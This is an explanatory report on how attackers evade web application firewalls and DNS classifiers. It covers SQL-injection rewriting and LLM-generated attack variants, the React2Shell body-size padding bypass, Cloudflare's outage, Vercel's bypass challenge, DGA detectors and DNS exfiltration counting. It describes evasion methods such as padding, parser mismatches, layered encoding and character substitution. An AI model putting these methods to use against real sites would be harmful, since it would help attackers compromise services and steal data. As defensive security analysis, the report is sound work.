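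Most of these services relied on hand-written rules. Qu and colleagues used Cloudflare's Pro plan, which does not include WAF Attack Score according to the current documentation, so the Cloudflare result is probably weak evidence about its learned classifier. Some failures were also unrelated to scoring. When the same attacks arrived inside JSON, a common data format, AWS missed 63.4% of them even without rewriting, and nearly all the rest got through once rewritten, partly because of a parser mismatch.

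F5, Cloudflare and Wallarm changed their firewalls after Qu and colleagues reported the problems. The table therefore describes older versions, and the order of the vendors may have changed since.

### Attacks written by language models

A language model can write new variants instead of choosing from a fixed list of changes. In *GenXSS*, Babaey and Ravindran (2025) had GPT-4o write 264 cross-site scripting attacks, 83% of which passed a validity check. They report that 80% bypassed ModSecurity with the OWASP rules, compared with 63% for attacks written by Google's Gemini Pro. Their system then groups the successful attacks and writes new firewall rules to block them.

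*Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (Karakoc and Yilmaz, 2026) reports a later and much larger test. Its main experiment used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 to generate 240,000 SQL injections. The models received relevant examples from public guides before writing each attack. Between 62% and 92% of the attacks evaded two learned firewalls, both research prototypes trained on public data. Less than 0.3% evaded ModSecurity or Coraza, two similar open-source firewalls that used the OWASP rules.

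The rules had an advantage here because the people who write them know the same public guides. Against commercial firewalls, the GPT-4o version got 49.5% of its attacks past Cloudflare and none past AWS. A second system, in which one language model wrote attacks and another criticised them, got 10.4% past Cloudflare and 33% past AWS.

An attack that passes the firewall may still fail in the database. Only about 64% of the GPT-4o version's attacks ran successfully on a test server. Karakoc and Yilmaz report an average bypass rate of 22.73% for this version, but they average in that 64% as if it were the bypass rate for an eleventh firewall. The average over the ten actual firewalls is 18.6%, and with that average the version no longer ranks first.

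In another experiment with clearer results, they gave the two-model system eleven known attacks as starting points, and 98.4% of the variants it wrote ran successfully. About 46% passed Cloudflare and 51% passed AWS. Even if all the broken variants were among those that passed, at least 44% of the variants both worked and got past Cloudflare. All the variants came from eleven attacks, so this doesn't mean 44% of all possible SQL injections would get through. The experiment also didn't test WAF Attack Score separately from the rest of Cloudflare's firewall.

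All three language models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models would probably do better, especially if they could adapt to the firewall's responses. According to Cloudflare, adapting matters more than producing many variants, because one rule can catch thousands of variants that share the same pattern.

### Training on rewritten attacks

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the defender adds rewritten attacks to the training data. Qu and colleagues tried this on the CNN with 1,341 examples. AdvSQLi's success rate fell from 26.5% to 18.4%, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 99.9% to 96.1%. That is an increase from one error per thousand items to 39, a serious drawback if many of those errors are false positives. Removing comments and control characters and making capitals uniform did not reduce accuracy, but it only lowered the success rate to 25.2%. Such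 simple normalisation leaves equivalent conditions, like those in the two versions of the book query, unchanged.

Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023), in *ModSec-AdvLearn*, combined learning with existing firewall rules. The OWASP set has 62 rules for SQL injection, each of which adds between two and five points when it matches. Experts chose those points by judgement. Floris and colleagues instead trained a model to choose them, using the formula

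f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₂x₆₂ + b

where xⱼ is 1 if rule j matches and 0 if it doesn't, wⱼ is the learned weight of that rule and b is a constant. They then used WAF-A-MoLE to rewrite 5,000 of the training attacks and trained the model again.

They tested the method on one dataset of artificial queries and another with harmless requests from real traffic. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. For the "attacked" columns, WAF-A-MoLE could query the model up to 2,000 times per attack and read its score.

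| Method | Artificial data | Artificial data, attacked | Real traffic | Real traffic, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard points, best rule level | 66.8% | 45.9% | 92.8% | 59.5% |
| Learned weights | 86.8% | 64.0% | 99.4% | 69.9% |
| Learned weights and adversarial training | 85.3% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 93.5% |

Adversarial training improved detection of rewritten attacks by 19 to 24 percentage points and lowered detection of ordinary ones by at most 1.5 points. WAF-A-MoLE could make more than a third of the rules match less often, but it could not affect some of the others, and its changes triggered a few rules that the original attacks had not. The retrained model gave more weight to the rules WAF-A-MoLE could not affect and to those its changes triggered.

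Floris and colleagues also tried limiting the size of each weight. If an attacker can switch off k rules, the score can fall by at most k times the largest weight. For example, switching off one rule removes only a tenth of a ten-point score if ten rules contribute equally, rather than all of it if one rule contributes every point. On the real-traffic dataset, this model detected 98.3% of rewritten attacks even without adversarial training. It detected only 58.7% on the artificial data, so limiting weights is not a reliable substitute for adversarial training.

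None of this needs to slow the firewall down, because the learned weights replace the old points and the firewall adds them up as before. One version reached 99.5% detection on real traffic with 31 of the 62 rules, which could save time. Rewriting the training attacks takes the most computation, up to 10 million queries, but visitors don't have to wait for it.

False positives are the harder problem because a rate of 1% is far too high for a large service, which might need 0.001%. The real-traffic test set contained 5,000 harmless requests, too few to measure a rate that low, since a single false positive would be 0.02%. The gains could be much smaller at a threshold that met the lower rate.

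The same data help explain why rules did so well in the language-model tests. On real traffic, switching on every standard rule reduced detection from 92.8% to 75.7% at the same 1% false positive rate, because the extra rules also matched harmless requests. Karakoc and Yilmaz sent only attacks to the firewalls, so their tests didn't measure false positives.

Adversarial training also depends on knowing which changes an attacker will make. Floris and colleagues used WAF-A-MoLE for both training and testing, and they acknowledge that new attacks can still evade the retrained model. A tool that makes different changes, such as AdvSQLi, would be a harder test.

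### Limiting attempts and input

A firewall can also limit the number of attempts. Cloudflare recommends bot detection for this purpose but gives no figures on how well that works. Suppose a site allows each client 20 blocked requests an hour. A search that needs 2,000 queries would take 100 hours, but one that needs ten would finish without reaching the limit. An attacker can also spread requests over many addresses, or test attacks on a private copy of an open-source firewall.

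False positives are a bigger obstacle to such limits than time. Hundreds of people in an office or on a mobile network can share one address, and a strict limit could block them all because of one person. Time matters less because Cloudflare's bot detector already looks up statistics about earlier requests within microseconds.

Another approach is to describe valid input and reject everything else. If a field accepts only a four-digit year, an attacker cannot rewrite an SQL command to fit. Cloudflare offers this for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The description of valid input either comes from the API's owner or is learned from traffic.

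Attackers can also exploit a firewall that learns from traffic by adding malicious requests to that traffic. *WAPP* (2026) tested a system that learns a description of each field and turns it into firewall rules. On fields with a narrow format, the rules blocked attacks that had bypassed the OWASP set. But they failed badly on a username field when malicious requests made up 0.5% of the training traffic, or about five requests among 990 harmless ones. In a separate test, filtering out suspicious training requests raised the system's measure of resistance from 53% to 90%. Free text remained difficult because a comment field has to accept almost anything, and tighter rules blocked legitimate comments.

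### What more computing time would change

A larger model could use word order and context, which Cloudflare's counts mostly discard. *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (Musoke, Badii and Ashlam, 2026) uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each query into 768 numbers. Three conventional classifiers score those numbers, and a small neural network combines the results. Changing capitals or spacing had no effect on detection, because DistilBERT treats such versions alike. The system was 99.81% accurate and wrongly flagged six of roughly 3,900 harmless queries, or about 0.15%.

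Musoke and colleagues report that the combined system classified 6,184 queries in 0.0136 seconds, about 140 times faster than the slowest of its three classifiers. That can't be the time for the whole system, which needs the slow classifier's output to finish. The times of all the parts add up to about 318 microseconds per query, apparently without DistilBERT itself. Cloudflare's complete scoring process takes 275 microseconds on average. The two systems ran on different hardware, but the larger model's improvement clearly comes with added processing time.

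With more time, a firewall could parse more of each request, use a larger model and compare the request with earlier probes. It would still need a low false positive rate, and its model would still lack examples of every equivalent attack. The LSTM in the AdvSQLi experiment read words in order and had no deadline, yet on one dataset it was easier to evade than the CNN.

A firewall also receives only the visitor's input, not the database command that the application will insert it into. Qu and colleagues could check whether a rewritten attack worked by running it against a test database, but a firewall would need a safe copy of each customer's application to do the same. A simpler remedy is for the site's programmers to use prepared statements, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database treats the input as data however the attacker writes it.

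## React2Shell and the limit on how much of a request is read

The body of a web request carries form entries and uploaded files. Most web firewalls inspect only the first part of it, so an attacker can place an attack after that part without needing to disguise it. In December 2025 attackers exploited this limit on sites with a severe flaw known as React2Shell. Cloudflare tried to inspect more of the body, but this led to an outage and a surge of false alarms.

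### Why a firewall stops reading

The headers of a web request arrive first and the body follows, often in many pieces, so a firewall can approve a request before the harmful part arrives. Positive Technologies' *WAF bypass in HTTP/2* (2026) gives the timing of one such failure. The firewall approved the request after 1 millisecond, when it had only the headers. The attack arrived half a second later, and the firewall detected it 1 millisecond after forwarding it. To avoid this, a firewall has to hold the body in memory until it reaches a verdict.

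The memory needed depends on how many bodies are arriving at once. By Little's law, a server that receives 5,000 uploads a second, each taking 2 seconds, has 10,000 in progress at any moment. The table shows the worst case, in which every upload fills the memory set aside for it. The arrival times assume a connection of 10 megabits a second. The figures in the last column are extrapolated from Cloudflare's laptop timings for counting three-byte sequences.

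| Inspection limit | Memory for 10,000 bodies | Time for one body to arrive | Time to count its sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 KB | 82 MB | 7 ms | 0.02 ms |
| 128 KB | 1.3 GB | 105 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 1 MB | 10.5 GB | 839 ms | 2.4 ms |

Most requests have small bodies or none, so ordinary traffic needs much less memory than this. But an attacker can send many large bodies slowly to keep the memory occupied. United Security Providers' *Handling large request and response payloads with OWASP CRS attack detection* warns that large limits can exhaust a server's memory and crash it. Large limits can also add delay, because the application has to wait for the firewall when it could have started work on the first few kilobytes.

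### The unread part

The firewall from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, inspects the first 8 KB of a request body sent to an Application Load Balancer, which distributes requests among a site's servers. For several other services, including the content delivery network CloudFront, it inspects the first 16 KB by default, and customers can raise the limit to 64 KB. Some of these services had a default of 8 KB until AWS doubled it (AWS, 2024). Before December 2025, Cloudflare inspected up to 128 KB for Enterprise customers and less for everyone else.

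Both companies send the whole body to the application, including the part the firewall has not read. Cloudflare marks the request as truncated, and customers can write rules that use that mark. AWS customers choose whether each rule checks the part of an oversized body within the limit, treats the request as a match, or treats it as harmless without checking anything. Outside AWS's web console, rules check only the part within the limit by default.

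Other vendors handle oversized requests differently. For *Bypassing WAFs Using Oversized Requests*, Buxbaum, a penetration tester, and Barbi put a deliberately vulnerable login page behind several firewalls and sent it an SQL injection with a large amount of filler in front. The default settings of Cloudflare, AWS, Google Cloud Armor and Sucuri all let the attack through. Azure's Application Gateway rejects oversized bodies in blocking mode, as does ModSecurity once the owner switches it from detection to blocking. Barracuda's firewall has no size limit by default.

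### The React2Shell flaw

React is a widely used JavaScript library for building web pages. Its Server Components feature runs part of an application on the server, and Next.js, a framework from the hosting company Vercel, builds on it. The server reconstructs objects from structured data that the browser sends. React did not properly check the types of these objects, so an attacker could reach a built-in JavaScript feature that runs text as code. This let the attacker run commands on the server with a single request and no login. The flaw, listed as CVE-2025-55182 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, has the maximum severity score of 10.

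Lachlan Davidson discovered the flaw and reported it to Meta on 29 November 2025. React and Vercel disclosed it and released patches on 3 December. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025) credits Meta and Vercel for coordinating with firewall vendors before the disclosure, which gave many unpatched sites some protection as soon as the flaw became public. Cloudflare's rule looked for a short string that the exploit needed.

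Davidson's research partner, Sylvie Mayer, describes what happened next on her site, sylvie.fyi. The two spent about ten hours trying to write the exploit without that text, with little success. Mayer then remembered that many firewalls stop reading a request at a certain size. She put about 500 KB of filler in front of the text, and the exploit got past Cloudflare on her own test site. The method also worked on the company sites they tried, where the amount of filler varied but was always less than 1 MB. They reported it to Cloudflare that night.

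Next.js rejects request bodies larger than 1 MB by default. On a site with a firewall limit of 128 KB, an attacker therefore had 896 KB that the application would read but the firewall would not. With a limit of 8 KB, the firewall skipped more than 99% of the largest permitted body.

A working exploit became public about 30 hours after the disclosure. Several people who had worked alongside its author told Mayer that firewall rules Amazon published had given them a big clue. Attackers were soon using filler too. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, a guide to the flaw by the security company Miggo, reports that most of the exploitation attempts Miggo was then observing abused inspection limits, but it gives no counts.

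### The outage and the reversal

On 5 December Cloudflare began raising its limit to 1 MB on all plans. Cloudflare's *Increased WAF payload limit for all plans* (2025) explains that this matched the usual maximum for React applications, so a site with default settings would no longer accept data that the firewall had not read.

Cloudflare introduced the larger limit gradually, but an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle it. Engineers switched the tool off because it had no effect on customers' traffic. They made this second change through a system that updates every server within seconds. On Cloudflare's older proxy, the change exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The proxy correctly skipped the test rules, but then tried to read their results and crashed because there were none. Affected sites returned an error page for nearly every request.

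The failure lasted from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, ending after Cloudflare undid the change. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the affected customers accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. At the network's 2025 average of 81 million requests a second, that share would be roughly 34 billion requests in 25 minutes. In its hurry to protect customers, Cloudflare had made the change that caused the crash, which was separate from the larger limit. Its newer proxy, written in Rust, did not have the bug. The company planned to make more of its systems let traffic through unscored after an internal error.

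Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) reports that the larger limit caused a surge of false positives, particularly from the company's own managed rules and its version of the OWASP rules. Cloudflare restored the lower limits for paid plans but kept 1 MB for Free plans, which had no such surge, probably because Free sites use a separate set of managed rules.

These are the limits in force in 2026:

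| Firewall | Default limit | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, Free | 1 MB | 1 MB |
| Cloudflare, Pro and Business | 8 KB | 1 MB on request |
| Cloudflare, Enterprise | 128 KB | 1 MB on request |
| AWS, Application Load Balancer and AppSync | 8 KB | 8 KB |
| AWS, CloudFront, API Gateway and several others | 16 KB | 64 KB |

The 8 KB figure for Pro and Business plans dates from the reversal. Cloudflare's 2026 documentation describes the limit on those plans only as lower than the Enterprise limit. If the 8 KB limit still applies, Cloudflare reads 128 times as much of a large request to a Free site as it does of the same request to a Business site.

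### Why reading more raised more false alarms

A firewall rule usually blocks a request if it finds a suspicious pattern anywhere in the text, so each extra kilobyte is another chance of an accidental match. Suppose a kilobyte of harmless text has a probability q of matching some rule. If the kilobytes are independent, the probability that a body of n kilobytes causes a false alarm is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

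With q at 1 in 100,000, the firewall wrongly blocks 0.008% of long bodies if it reads 8 KB of each, 0.13% if it reads 128 KB, and 1% if it reads 1 MB. Raising the limit above 8 KB doesn't affect bodies shorter than that. Matches are less evenly spread in real text, where a file of SQL examples might match dozens of rules and a long novel none, but reading more of each body can only increase the number wrongly blocked.

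Under the OWASP rules, the points from harmless matches far apart in a long document can also add up to a block. One rule fires when a single form field contains more than twelve special characters. A long comment with several quotations and brackets could easily exceed that. Microsoft advises customers of its Azure firewall to switch this rule off.

Cloudflare attributes the surge to existing rules. Its analysts had presumably tuned these on traffic cut off at the old limits, so the rules had never run on the later part of a long body. Long bodies are also more likely to contain documents, source code or other material that resembles an attack. A rule that had worked well for years could suddenly start blocking customers even though no one had changed it.

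### The limit and the learned score

Cloudflare's December statements about the limit concerned its rules, most of which people write by hand. Its machine-learning classifier, WAF Attack Score, also reads the body, but neither the documentation nor Cloudflare's detailed account of the classifier's speed gives a size limit. The score probably depends on the same part of the body as the rules. If a customer blocks requests with a low score, Cloudflare must calculate the score before it forwards the request. The proxy then holds only the part of the body within the limit, so the model could hardly read more than that, though it could read less.

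Cloudflare's *Stop attacks before they are known* (2022) reports that in October 2022 the learned score flagged attacks on Apache Commons Text, a Java library, that Cloudflare's managed rules did not immediately block. But training cannot help the classifier detect an attack in a part of the request that it does not read.

Reading 1 MB would also slow down this classifier, because counting the sequences would take about 2.4 milliseconds, nearly nine times the current average for scoring a whole request. The neural network would take no longer than it does now, but it would have to detect a short exploit in counts from a million bytes of filler. Cloudflare's published padding test used a 100-kilobyte string, a tenth of that length.

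### Vercel's bypass challenge

A firewall that reads the whole body can still miss an attack if it interprets the body differently from the application, a problem called a parser mismatch. Vercel paid researchers to find such mismatches in its own firewall, offering $50,000 soon after the disclosure for each new technique that got React2Shell past its protections. According to Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell*, 116 researchers took part and sent 156 reports. Vercel validated 38 of them and paid $1 million for 20 distinct techniques. Mayer, who found five techniques with Davidson, says Vercel paid for 23.

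Hacktron's *$170k in Bypasses* (2026) explains how one team earned its share. The team put a small application on Vercel that returned the form data it received, and compared this with what the firewall blocked. Many web forms use a format in which the sender chooses a separator and names it in a header, so that the receiver can tell where each field starts and ends. Vercel's firewall checked the fields and ignored everything outside them. If the header was ambiguous, the firewall and the application could use different separators. The firewall then found no fields to check, and the application received the complete attack.

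Other techniques used unusual character encodings. The application decoded the bytes into ordinary text, but the firewall searched them without decoding them and found nothing suspicious. The firewall also failed open at first, forwarding any request it could not parse. Vercel soon changed it to block such requests, but this did not help when the firewall and the application could both parse a request but interpreted it differently.

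Davidson and Mayer found that React could decode the same text repeatedly, so if a firewall removes three layers of encoding, an attacker can add a fourth. Vercel now decodes until no encoding remains, which takes extra passes over the text. Davidson and Mayer also assembled the telltale text inside the application from harmless pieces, so that it never appeared in the request. The firewall parsed the request correctly but could not run it to find out what it would do. In *Playing Cat and Mouse with WAF*, two other participants, maple3142 and Ginoah, count ten bypasses of their own, five based on parsing differences and five on a new way to carry out the exploit.

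Vercel updated the firewall 20 times in the first 48 hours and cut its average response time to reports from two hours to thirty minutes. Hacktron inferred from its tests that the firewall eventually stopped dividing the form into fields and instead searched the whole body after removing some of the encoding, so the two programs could no longer place the start of a field differently. Hacktron notes that this method is slower and may increase false positives. For instance, the firewall could block a developer who submits an article quoting the exploit.

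Vercel had an advantage over most firewall companies because the sites it hosts run on similar software. Cloudflare and AWS protect applications written in many languages, each with its own parsers, and their firewalls cannot match the way every parser reads a request.

After the challenge, Hacktron tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, could find the same gaps. When Hacktron gave it only an encoded example of the attack, the model made little progress. When Hacktron gave it a reconstruction of the firewall, its source code and a way to test requests, it found every bypass the team had found by hand. An attacker who can build a good copy of a firewall may therefore need far less work from skilled people than Vercel paid for.

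### Closing the gap

The simplest remedy is to block any request too long for the firewall to read completely. This takes almost no computing time, since the sender usually states the length of the body in advance. But it also blocks legitimate uploads, including nearly every photograph, because most are larger than 8 KB. AWS recommends allowing large bodies only for requests that need them, but attackers can still use the unread space in the requests this allows. Miggo suggested blocking only oversized requests to React's server functions, but warned that even this could break file uploads and long forms.

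Such a rule uses the field that gives a body's full length, which Cloudflare's *http.request.body.size* lists as available only on Enterprise plans. Pro and Business customers need the rule most, because they have the smallest inspection limit.

Cloudflare's paid customers can instead ask for a 1 MB limit on a particular site. The site's owner can run the rules in log mode first and correct those that match legitimate traffic, which Cloudflare could not do for every customer in an emergency. A higher limit closes the gap completely only if the application rejects anything longer. AWS customers can't raise the limit to 1 MB, so they would have to lower the application's own maximum to match the firewall's limit. A lower maximum is reasonable for a login form but not for a page that accepts documents.

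Newer products look for signs other than the attack text. In September 2026 Cloudflare introduced profiles that learn what valid requests to an application look like, including the usual length of each field. Half a megabyte of filler in a field that normally holds a name would stand out if the profile measures the whole field. In October the company launched the detection that compares requests with responses. Cloudflare (2026) says it can find successful exploits that inspecting requests alone can miss, but it finds them only after they have succeeded.

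Vercel added a protection inside the application, where it doesn't matter how the request was written. It stops React from running text as code while building a page, a capability that legitimate applications did not appear to use. The protection covers 96% of Vercel's traffic and records each attack it stops, so Vercel can tell when an exploit has got past the firewall. Based on these records, Vercel calls the firewall highly effective. But the records cannot cover the time before Vercel installed the protection. Mayer reports that on the day after disclosure, the exploit ran normally on a Vercel site once it was past the firewall.

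Only a patch removes the flaw, and Vercel acknowledges that platform protections "only buy time". That time is useful because an update can break a working site and some owners don't know they use the affected software. Vendors took the same approach to later flaws. After two critical flaws in the programming language PHP became public in October 2026, *PHP2Shell* (Fodor, 2026) advised site owners to add a firewall rule before patching their servers. In November, Cloudflare (2026) gave all customers, including those on Free plans, a rule against ruby2shell, a flaw in applications built with the Ruby frameworks Rails and Sinatra.

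Sometimes a firewall can't provide even this temporary protection. When React and Vercel disclosed another group of vulnerabilities in May 2026, existing rules covered some of them. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes several others as "not possible to block in WAF," and the company urges customers to update their applications immediately.

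## DNS classifiers that judge single names or count leaked data

A domain name can have at most 255 characters, so a DNS resolver can read every name in full, and attackers cannot hide anything beyond an inspection limit as they did with React2Shell. Memory is the scarcer resource, because a resolver may serve thousands of machines and needs its memory to store recent answers. Many DNS classifiers therefore judge each name by itself and keep no record of it, so attackers can get past them with names that each look ordinary. Another kind of classifier keeps a compressed count of the data that each domain receives. It can detect a leak spread across innocent-looking queries, but only if the leak is fast enough.

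### Names that malware generates

Malware usually needs further instructions after infecting a machine. If it fetched them from one fixed domain, defenders could block that domain and cut the operator off from every infected machine. Many malware families therefore contain a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which calculates a long list of domain names from a shared starting value such as the date. The operator runs the same algorithm, registers a few of the names and waits for the infected machines to try them. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (Drichel, Meyer and Meyer, 2024) points out that this favours the attacker, because defenders have to block every name and the operator needs only one that works.

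The simplest algorithms string random letters together, and the results look unlike names that people choose. Peck, Nie and colleagues (2019), in *CharBot*, list the features that two detectors of the time measured. They include the name's length, its shares of digits and vowels, its runs of consonants, how common its letter pairs are in ordinary text, and its entropy. Entropy measures how varied the characters are:

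H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the name made up of the i-th different character. `google` repeats two of its letters and has an entropy of 1.92 bits. `xkqzvw` has six different letters and reaches 2.58 bits, the maximum for six characters. But `planet` also reaches 2.58 bits, so entropy alone can't separate a word from gibberish. The share of vowels can, since it is a third in `planet` and zero in `xkqzvw`.

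Both detectors combined their features in a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. Neural networks such as LSTMs instead learn their own features from the characters. With either model, a detector that needs only the name can block a domain before the resolver looks it up, and it doesn't have to store anyone's browsing history.

### CharBot and later tests of evasion

CharBot showed that an attacker has to change only two characters of a popular name. The program picks the characters at random, replaces them and adds a common ending such as .com or .info, so `wikipedia` might become `wikqpedi7` before the ending is added. Peck and colleagues checked 500 of its names and found none registered, so an attacker could have registered any of them.

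They tested three detectors trained on popular names and names from real malware. The last column shows the results after they had added 100,000 CharBot names to the training data:

| Detector and false positive rate | Malware names caught | CharBot names caught | CharBot names caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 0.1% | 96.8% | 5.6% | 55.2% |
| Random forest (B-RF), 0.1% | 85.7% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
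| LSTM, 1% | 99.3% | 15.5% | 81.1% |
| Random forest (B-RF), 1% | 94.7% | 27.6% | 64.3% |
| Random forest (FANCI), 1% | 74.5% | 3.1% | 22.3% |

Replacing two characters in a popular domain name leaves its length and most of its letter pairs unchanged, so a detector strict enough to catch the altered name would also block many real ones. Peck and colleagues concluded that detectors that use only the name are inherently vulnerable, and recommended adding other information, such as how often machines have looked up the name.

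How well detectors catch CharBot depends heavily on their training data. *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* (2020) repeated the test with four detectors whose harmless examples were real failed lookups from a university network instead of popular names. They caught 98% to 99% of CharBot names at a false positive rate of 1%, and 81% to 94% at 0.1%. CharBot imitates popular names, so its names look less like failed lookups. An attacker could imitate failed lookups instead, but would first need a collection of them from a large network.

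Classifying only failed lookups suits a monitor better than an inline classifier. A lookup can be classed as failed only after the resolver has attempted it, and lookups of the name the operator registered succeed. The detector can therefore reveal an infected machine, but it is not in the path of the query that reaches the operator. One of the detectors also had a false positive rate about three times as high when its developers trained it at the university and tested it in a company (0.47% compared with 0.15%).

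Drichel and colleagues trained on failed lookups too, and their detector was still easy to evade. They wrote 32 white-box attacks, 19 of which made the detector miss nearly every generated name. Changing one well-chosen character was enough to evade detection for 94% of names. Few attackers know a deployed model's parameters, but they could exploit one weakness without them. The harmless training names contained a fair number of hyphens and the malware names almost none, so the model had learned to treat hyphens as a sign that a name was harmless. When they replaced about half of each generated name's characters with hyphens, the detector missed 99.9% of the names.

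Adversarial training with the paper's attacks reduced the share of hyphen-trick names that the detector missed to 40%, although none of the training attacks used that trick deliberately. For a similar trick, padding names to 48 characters, the share missed fell from 96% to 2.4%. The retrained detector also caught more ordinary malware names than before, whereas the CNN in the AdvSQLi experiment lost accuracy when it was made more robust. Retraining doesn't enlarge the model, so each query should take as long as before. But a white-box attack that swaps up to ten characters still succeeded 96% of the time.

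### Detectors grow old

Generated names and legitimate ones both change over the years. Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026), in *DRIFT*, trained detectors on names from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on each year from 2020 to 2025. Their detector, a pair of transformer networks that read a name as characters and as fragments of words, had the best overall accuracy of the twelve they compared. From 2020 to 2025, the share of malware names it missed rose from 4.0% to 6.7%, and its false positive rate rose from 3.3% to 9.7%.

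For nearly every detector, most of the increase in false positives came in 2024. Lee and colleagues attribute this to new naming habits, but their sample also shrank, from about 15.6 million harmless names for 2022 to 1.9 million for 2024, which may explain part of the jump. Their detector wrongly flagged names such as `hexieshaanxi`, a legitimate Chinese domain, and `jgpnis`, an abbreviation for the city transport of Niš in Serbia.

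Wrongly blocking 9.7% of harmless names would be too many for a resolver. But Lee and colleagues counted each name once, while real traffic consists largely of repeated queries for a few popular names, which an allowlist can exempt. With an allowlist, the share of queries wrongly blocked would probably be much lower, but the errors would fall on small and foreign sites.

The larger model scores about 27,500 names a second on a fast graphics card in batches of 1,024, so a resolver with a million queries a second would need 37 such cards. At that speed, the first name in each batch waits up to 37 milliseconds for the others to arrive, and scoring takes about 37 milliseconds more if the card handles one batch after another. Cloudflare avoided this kind of delay by scoring web requests one at a time.

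Attackers can also stop using random letters altogether. Wong and Hastings (2026), in *Gravity Falls*, collected domains from a text-message phishing campaign that changed its naming method about once a year. They ran older open-source detectors on 3,000 domains of each type. These are the shares caught by a set of fixed rules, Exp0se, and a neural network, DGAD:

| Campaign year and type of name | Fixed rules | Neural network |
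|---|---|---|
| 2022, random letters | 91.7% | 91.2% |
| 2023, two dictionary words joined | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| 2024, parcel deliveries | 39.8% | 0.2% |
| 2025, road tolls and fines | 46.7% | 0.6% |

The later names had to look credible to people as well as get past filters, so they contained familiar words and brands. Newer detectors would probably do better on names made of joined words, since Lee and colleagues designed theirs partly for such names. But a name that suggests a parcel service may belong to a real one, and a detector can't tell from the letters alone. Wong and Hastings recommend using fast name checks only for random strings, and adding evidence such as the message text and the hosting company for other names.

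### Stealing data through DNS queries

Evidence from earlier queries is particularly important when the queries carry stolen data. Suppose malware has copied credit card numbers from a shop's tills. It encodes each number as text and looks up a name containing that text, such as `1aB34.mal.com`, where `mal.com` is a domain the attacker has registered. The resolver has never seen this name, so it sends the query, and the data in it, to the name server for `mal.com`, which the attacker runs. Security researchers call this DNS exfiltration. Many organisations barely monitor DNS traffic, and they can't block it without losing internet access.

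Over about six months in 2014, thieves used malware called FrameworkPOS to steal the card details of 56 million customers of the American retailer Home Depot in this way. Each query is short and may look like the technical names that legitimate software uses. The total amount of data sent to one domain is a better sign of theft, but a resolver that stored every query to calculate it would soon run out of memory.

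Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai, in *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection*, set two conditions for running a detection method on the resolver. The time to classify a query must stay constant however many queries came before it, and memory must grow more slowly than the number of queries. They judged only one of the 12 earlier methods in their comparison table suitable for real-time use.

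Their own method, ibHH for short, splits each name into a registered domain (`mal.com`) and a subdomain (`1aB34`). For each domain it estimates

I(domain) = the sum of the lengths of all different subdomains queried

A million queries for `www.example.com` add three characters to the total for `example.com`, because they repeat the same subdomain. Queries carrying stolen data keep introducing new subdomains, so the total grows with nearly every query. Encoding lengthens the data, so the total overstates how much was stolen, but Ozery and colleagues got worse results when they used entropy instead. The method has no trained model and needs no labelled examples. It raises an alert, and can block further queries, when the estimate for a domain exceeds a threshold.

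### Counting without keeping a list

To count different subdomains exactly, a program would have to store all of them. ibHH instead uses HyperLogLog++, an algorithm that estimates how many different items a stream contains. It applies a hash function, which turns each item into a string of bits that looks random. About one string in 1,024 starts with at least ten zeros, so if the longest run of leading zeros so far is ten, the stream has probably contained around 1,000 different items. A repeated item always produces the same string, so it doesn't change the estimate.

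A single string that has a long run by chance could distort such an estimate, so the algorithm divides the items among many small counters, records the longest run in each and combines the results. ibHH uses 4,096 counters per domain, which keeps the typical error below 2%. Together they take about 3 KB, whether they summarise a thousand queries or a billion.

HyperLogLog++ counts items, but ibHH needs to count characters, so Ozery and colleagues add one item for each character in a subdomain. For `1aB34`, the items are `1aB340`, `1aB341` and so on up to `1aB344`, which raise the estimate by about five, the length of the subdomain. The number of steps depends on the name's length, which can't exceed 255 characters, so the time per query has a fixed upper limit.

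Even at 3 KB per domain, counts for every domain on the internet would take too much memory, so ibHH keeps counts for a fixed number of domains, usually 1,000. It selects them with a second hash function that assigns each full name a number between 0 and 1. A domain's seed is the smallest number assigned to any of its names so far. When the cache is full and another domain enters, ibHH evicts the domain with the largest seed. From then on, a new domain can enter only if one of its names gets a number below that seed.

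This favours domains with many different subdomains, because each new subdomain is another chance of a low number. The smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/(n + 1). A domain with one subdomain therefore has an average seed of 0.5, while a domain with 999 has an average seed of 0.001 and is very unlikely to be evicted. In one test, enlarging the cache from 1,000 to 10,000 entries did not change the number of alerts.

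The limit for entry can only fall, which makes it increasingly hard for new domains to enter the cache. To correct this, ibHH empties the cache every two minutes. The reset also creates an observation window, so a threshold of 5 bytes a second means 600 characters within one two-minute window.

### One query, step by step

The conference slides for *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Exfiltration Detection* (Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai, 2024) include an example with a threshold of 1,000 characters. The cache already holds `mal.com` with an estimate of 993 when an infected machine looks up `1aB34.mal.com`.

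The resolver first checks an allowlist and does not find `mal.com`, so ibHH calculates the hash number for the full name, perhaps 0.42. The domain is already in the cache with a seed of perhaps 0.002, so the seed does not change. ibHH then adds the five items for `1aB34` to the domain's counters, and the estimate rises to 998. This is still below the threshold, so the resolver answers normally and the attacker receives the five characters.

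The next query, for `2bCd4.mal.com`, raises the estimate to 1,003, so the resolver refuses to look up the name and alerts the security team. The attacker has received about 998 characters by then, and inline detection can only stop the rest from leaking.

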